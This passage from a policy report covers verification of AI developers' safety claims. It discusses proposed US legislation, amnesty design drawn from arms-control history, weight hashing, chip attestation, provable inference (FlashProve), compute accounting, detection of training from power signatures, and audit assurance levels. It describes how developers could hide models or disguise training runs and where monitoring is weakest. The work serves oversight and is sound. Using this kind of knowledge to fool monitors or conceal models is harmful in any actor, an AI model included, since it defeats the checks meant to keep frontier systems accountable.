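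| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, not passed |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Only for an imminent risk above the thresholds | Private draft |

None of these was law, and their prospects were uncertain. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The White House was also acting without a new law. Its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues note.

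The SAFE AI Act would address several weaknesses in voluntary testing. Government evaluators would have a legal right to be in the company, so the company could not end their access after a critical finding. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would reduce portfolio blindness. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, a long time in AI development, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately.

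Emergency powers are useful only if someone can tell when to use them. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises this concern about the federal proposals and California's November recommendations, neither of which was law yet. It asks what evidence would justify a shutdown, who could order it, and whether anyone had tested the procedure.

The power to block dangerous models also does not by itself punish deception. If the government would block a model whether the developer disclosed a danger or evaluators discovered it, the developer would lose nothing extra by trying to hide the danger first. Lawmakers would need a separate penalty for misleading evaluators. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act would create civil penalties for violations.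 These could punish deception if they clearly applied to false or incomplete statements.

### Offering amnesty for late admissions

Heavy penalties can discourage confession. A host that has already lied, and would face the same penalty of 30 whether it confessed or inspectors caught it, would keep hiding as long as it had any chance of escape. If the penalty for confessing were only 5, the host would do better to confess once the probability of detection rose above 37.5%. Amnesty therefore works best when inspectors are already fairly good at detection.

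A lighter penalty for confessing also weakens the deterrent against lying in the first place. Suppose that half of all cheats would see detection coming in time to confess and receive a penalty of 5 instead of 30. The average penalty would fall to 17.5, and a cheat would break even at a detection probability of 36% instead of 25%. Some hosts that would otherwise have been honest would try lying first.

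When inspectors proved that an Iraqi declaration was incomplete, Iraq typically made another partial admission and presented it as complete, a pattern that Tucker calls "cheat and retreat". An amnesty for each admission would have rewarded this behaviour. But Iraq's more extensive disclosures in 1995 mostly deepened suspicion, so it had little reason to disclose more.

Libya is a more encouraging case, in which amnesty produced a major but incomplete disclosure. In December 2003 its government admitted to secret nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions the following year. Inspectors gained access to a nuclear programme they had known little about. But after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities declared chemical weapons that he had not.

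A narrower amnesty could keep much of the benefit. It might have an early deadline, cover only matters that inspectors had not yet raised, and lapse if the host left anything out. Inspectors would have to keep some of their evidence secret, or a host that was hiding something could confess only to what the inspectors already knew.

AI regulators could similarly let a developer correct a safety report without penalty for a fixed period. After that, the developer would face the full penalty for any errors it had hidden. Brundage and colleagues propose a related safeguard for audits, giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. The grace period would also help honest developers, who make mistakes too and might otherwise hesitate to admit them.

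### Which rules have the best evidence?

The ranking below reflects how well the historical record supports each rule, so a rule may rank low because few people have tried it.

1. **Outside information.** In Iraq and North Korea, inspectors used it to identify particular things that the host had hidden, and the path from the tip to the discovery is usually clear.
2. **Inspectors' choice of sites.** The comparison between Assad's Syria and its successor is strong evidence, although the new government helped in other ways as well.
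3. **Consequences.** Iraq repeatedly gave way to credible threats. It is harder to know how many violations the threat of punishment has prevented, because a government that decides not to cheat leaves nothing to find.
4. **Surprise.** The theory is clear, but UNSCOM usually combined surprise with its own choice of site, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.
5. **The Additional Protocol.** Inspectors use it widely, mostly in states that probably have little to hide.
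6. **Whistleblower protection.** Insiders have supplied important evidence, but there is little sign yet of how much laws such as SB 53 increase reporting.
7. **Amnesty.** There are few cases, and in Libya the disclosure was incomplete.
8. **Challenge inspections.** Nobody has used them, so there is no direct evidence that they work.

Whistleblower protection may deserve higher priority for AI than for arms control. Iraqi scientists who spoke to inspectors risked their lives, whereas an AI company's employees mainly risk their jobs, careers and money, which laws can protect much more effectively.

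## Checking that the tested AI model is the one in use and that none is hidden

An AI evaluator with a legal right of access still needs to know whether the model it tested is the one people are using, and whether the developer has other, undisclosed models. Weapons inspectors have similar worries, but the materials they look for are much harder to copy, change or move without leaving evidence.

### Why a model is harder to track than plutonium

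A government needs a reactor and years of work to make plutonium, and the work leaves waste and traces that inspectors can date, as they did in North Korea. An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta lets anyone download, has 400 billion of them. At four bits each, they take up about 200 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection could copy in under three minutes. The copy is identical to the original, and the only traces of copying are computer records that the developer controls. A developer can also change a model's behaviour with far less computing power than it used to train it.

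Training a leading model from scratch is much harder to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, usually for months. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power can be measured and that only a few companies have enough of it. In their summary of a podcast about a proposed international agreement, Rodriguez and Cox give an estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare.

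Evaluators can therefore use cryptography and statistics to track a known model, and count chips and measure electricity use to look for large hidden ones.

### Fingerprinting the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always produces the same string, changing a single weight produces a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. An evaluator can publish the fingerprint of the model it tested without revealing the weights.

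Any developer could do this today at almost no expense. But a matching fingerprint proves only that two files are identical, not that the developer's computers use that file to answer customers' questions.

A fingerprint mismatch proves little by itself. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, which changes the fingerprint as completely as retraining would. An evaluator who finds a mismatch should ask what changed before suspecting deception.

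### Attestation by the chips

Hardware attestation links a model's fingerprint to a running machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes two security features that make this possible. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential Computing protects a program and its data while they are in use, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter them. The chip can then use a secret key to sign a statement about which software and weights it has loaded. If the chip is trustworthy and the fingerprint in that statement matches the tested model's, the evaluator knows that the tested model is the one running.

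MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a digest of a longer report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, suggests requiring proof that the evaluated model is the same one being trained or used. This could expose a developer that submitted a weaker model for testing.

The need to trust the chip is a serious limitation. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a May meeting of researchers and engineers, outsiders must trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys. Confidential Computing also gives limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which matters because a developer under inspection may have the chips in its own building.

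Some versions of these features are already common, but they are generally unsuitable for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Developers might also have to replace insecure chips, which would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues mention a pilot in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried protected evaluations on secure chips, but only with small, non-commercial systems.

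### Comparing and repeating answers

Evaluators can also compare the tested model with the public product without relying on the chips. They can record how often the tested model gives each answer to a set of questions, then ask the public product the same questions. Brundage and colleagues call this record a statistical model signature.

Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and the product does so 50% of the time. An evaluator needs about 270 answers from the product to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error in either direction. If the product says "yes" 59% of the time, the evaluator needs about 26,000. The comparison therefore detects a completely different model well but a slightly altered one poorly, unless the evaluator happens to ask about whatever changed. It is cheap and requires only ordinary access, but its results are probabilistic, and new filters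 or instructions could also explain a difference.

Repeating the calculation gives stronger evidence. The developer records users' requests and the model's answers, and a computer that both sides trust reruns a random sample with the tested weights. The answers should match, but the same model can answer the same request differently. Models often choose words partly at random, rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers, and some models process several requests together in a way that affects the answers.

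Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles and give a fairly simple remedy for each, such as recording the random choices and rerunning whole batches of requests. At the May workshop, the researcher Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that dealt with the problem. Each rerun takes roughly as much computing as the original answer, so checking one answer in a hundred would add about 1% to the developer's computing costs. However, the developer must let the trusted computer use the model's weights, and the check covers only recorded requests.

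### Proving which model answered

Inference means running a trained model to get answers. Provable inference lets an outsider check which weights produced an answer without seeing the weights or trusting the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights. It then supplies an answer with a zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic proof that the developer correctly computed the answer from the question using the committed weights. The proof reveals nothing about the weights themselves.

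Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype, FlashProve, whose code is public.

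Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). FlashProve covers about 110 tokens a second on a single high-end chip, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds of chip time.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the developer spends about 39 minutes preparing the commitment, which then covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The main burden is making the proof, which takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing the answer.

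Few developers would pay that for every answer, but they may not need to. FlashProve produces proofs after the answers, so an evaluator could collect answers and then choose at random which ones the developer must prove. If a proof takes 80 times as much computing as an answer, proving one answer in 1,000 adds 8% to the developer's computing costs. If a different model had produced 1% of the answers, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and the developer could not give a valid proof for it. The sample would have to include answers to ordinary customers, because the evaluator's own requests would not show which model answered other people.

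FlashProve is not ready for this yet. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), which is too few for a long document or most of the work that AI agents do. Anthropic describes the research as "intermediate progress". *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another group's system for proving a language model's calculations from start to finish.

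People must also trust the software that checks the proofs. Anthropic's model Claude, whose choices can be hard to audit, helped build FlashProve, so the team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. This rules out many mistakes. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, its Lean version and the program people run describe exactly the same system, so somebody still has to compare them.

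Even a perfect proof of which weights produced an answer would leave out much of what determines a product's behaviour. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a case in which Anthropic set up Claude Fable to give less help with some questions about developing frontier AI, without making this clear to users. After public criticism, Anthropic began sending those questions to another model and telling users about it. Forethought concludes that developers can make other invisible changes while a model is in use, without retraining it. An evaluator therefore needs to check the instructions and filters as well as the weights. A proof about a public model also wouldn't solve portfolio blindness, because it wouldn't show whether the developer has hidden models.

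### Counting computing power

Compute accounting can help to find a model that the developer has not declared. An inspector estimates how many operations the developer's chips performed and compares the total with the uses it declared:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the declared uses add up to 2.5 × 10^26, about 0.6 × 10^26 operations, or a fifth of the total, are unexplained.

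The missing fifth could be a hidden training run or an error. The least certain number is probably the share of capacity used. If the true share was 32%, the chips performed only 2.5 × 10^26 operations and nothing is missing. If it was 48%, they performed 3.7 × 10^26 and a third is missing.

The declared figure may also be misleading, even if the developer is honest. To save memory during training, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can add about a third to the number of operations. If all the declared work was training of this kind and the developer left out the repeated calculations, its chips actually performed about 3.3 × 10^26 operations for that work, which would more than close the gap.

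Measurement uncertainty can also hide a real undeclared run. If inspectors can measure the total only to within 10%, they cannot distinguish an undeclared run of 3 × 10^25 operations from measurement error. 10,000 of the chips could do that many operations in the 90 days, and it is three times the threshold above which the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. With a million chips and the same percentage error, a run ten times larger could go unnoticed. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large plants, where a small percentage of "material unaccounted for" may be a lot of plutonium.

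Better measurement would reduce the margin. Baker and colleagues suggest measuring electricity close to the chips, because a meter for the whole building also counts cooling and other equipment, but this would need many more sensors. Inspectors could take readings at random times, protect the meters with packaging that shows tampering, and read them on site while the owner watches. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check that it used as much computing power as the developer said.

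All of this covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues divide the whole task into four parts:

1. Check that the developer described its declared work accurately.
2. Check that the declared work followed the rules.
3. Look for undeclared work in known data centres.
4. Look for hidden data centres.

A concealer will usually choose the part where inspectors are weakest. If inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting a violation in each of the first three parts but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a well-informed concealer has about a 20% chance of being caught, and improving the meters would not change that.

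MIRI points out that inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips almost immediately with current technology. Chips could also report their approximate location, although someone with enough resources might be able to make today's chips report a false location.

### What an electricity meter can reveal

Inspectors who cannot examine a data centre's computers may still be able to tell from an electricity meter that it is training a model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for a regular dip in power use during training. About once a second, the chips switch from intense calculation to exchanging results, which uses less electricity. Inference has no such regular cycle.

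In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training, a meter taking at least two readings a second detected 96% or more of training runs from five minutes of data. It gave a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute periods when the data centre was only running inference. There are 288 such periods in a day, so a data centre that ran only inference all day would set off about three false alarms.

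Combining a day's readings works better. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways for an operator to disguise training. Even against the most effective one, a day of readings caught at least 87% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing power to produce an equally good model. In the earlier model of the concealer's gamble, a meter like this would raise both the probability of detection and the cost of hiding.

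The evidence is preliminary because it comes from simulated electricity use, not a real data centre. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. The simulated training run dominated the data centre's load, and the simulations treated several smaller runs as normal background, so they do not show that a meter could find a small hidden run.

### How much deception could an audit detect?

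Brundage and colleagues combine many of these checks in their four AI Assurance Levels. The costs in the table are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious failures of safeguards | Undisclosed models, abilities that are hard to bring out, or any intentional concealment |
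| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Some information about the model's workings, samples of training records, internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results, and policies that staff do not follow | Undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment or sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | The inside of every model, detailed compute accounting, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring or the supply of chips |
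| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all relevant computing, several independent audit teams, and short-notice visits | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion, or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At the lowest level, auditors largely take the company's word for what it has and does, so a clean report is almost no evidence about whether it is hiding models.

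Auditors at the second level collect more evidence for themselves but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. At the third level, they look for deception but have to assume that their monitoring works. Only the fourth level is designed to withstand a determined and well-funded attempt to cheat. Its auditors would make unannounced visits, offer rewards to people who report undeclared computing power, and attack their own monitoring systems to find weaknesses.

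METR's November study of Anthropic, in which the company could decline requests, seems closer to the second level than the third.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that the second level could be ready by the middle of the year, the third possibly by early 2027 and the fourth possibly by late 2027. They called the last two dates uncertain and dependent on significant investment starting soon. FlashProve is some progress since then, because it is the kind of tool that higher levels would need. But it is a prototype that can check one short answer, which is still a long way from continuously monitoring a whole company.

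### Verifying agreements between countries

Much of this research began with agreements between countries, which need stronger checks because a government can hide more than a company. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists some claims that a country might want to prove, such as that certain chips run only inference, or that the model on them has passed agreed tests. Amodo develops verification systems, so it has an interest in governments wanting them.

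Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 18 experts. They concluded that countries could eventually build six largely separate layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that monitor data passing between chips
- sensors that measure electricity use or other physical signs
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

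Separate layers would help a great deal if they were independent. Three layers that each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation would together have an 88% chance. But if all three depended on the same chip, one flaw in it could defeat them all.

*Verification for International AI Governance* finds that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One way would be to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had inspected, where they could analyse secret information. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

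Much of the technology does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues warn that countries could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, although interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who says he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if countries agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Working verification tools would let them turn the data centres back on.

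Researchers also disagree about what to build first. Checking that chips run only approved models would be enough to support a pause in training. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) supports work on the first kind of check but argues against devoting nearly all effort to it.

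Verification could also expose secrets, a risk that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges in its own proposal. Under the system that Baker and colleagues describe, for example, developers would have to declare their weights, training data and code. To protect this material, a computer secured by both sides could process it and release only a short answer, such as whether the developer had complied. Electricity meters also reveal little about a model's design. Such tools could ease the trade-off between transparency and security, as the missile-plant sensor did in the treaty of the 1980s.

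Countries may not trust the chips themselves, especially if a rival designed or made them. At the highest level that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors would take apart random samples of chips to look for tampering. Baker and colleagues also suggest scanning chips and comparing the scans with the published designs. Sensors outside the chips provide a separate check because they do not rely on data from the chips.

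Small hidden training runs are the hardest problem to solve permanently. Baker and colleagues mainly consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a smaller project could fall below that threshold. As chips and training methods improve, developers will also need fewer chips to train a model of any given ability. They therefore doubt that verification could keep a dangerous ability out of reach forever. Baker and colleagues think its role is to monitor the most advanced models, so that people can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.
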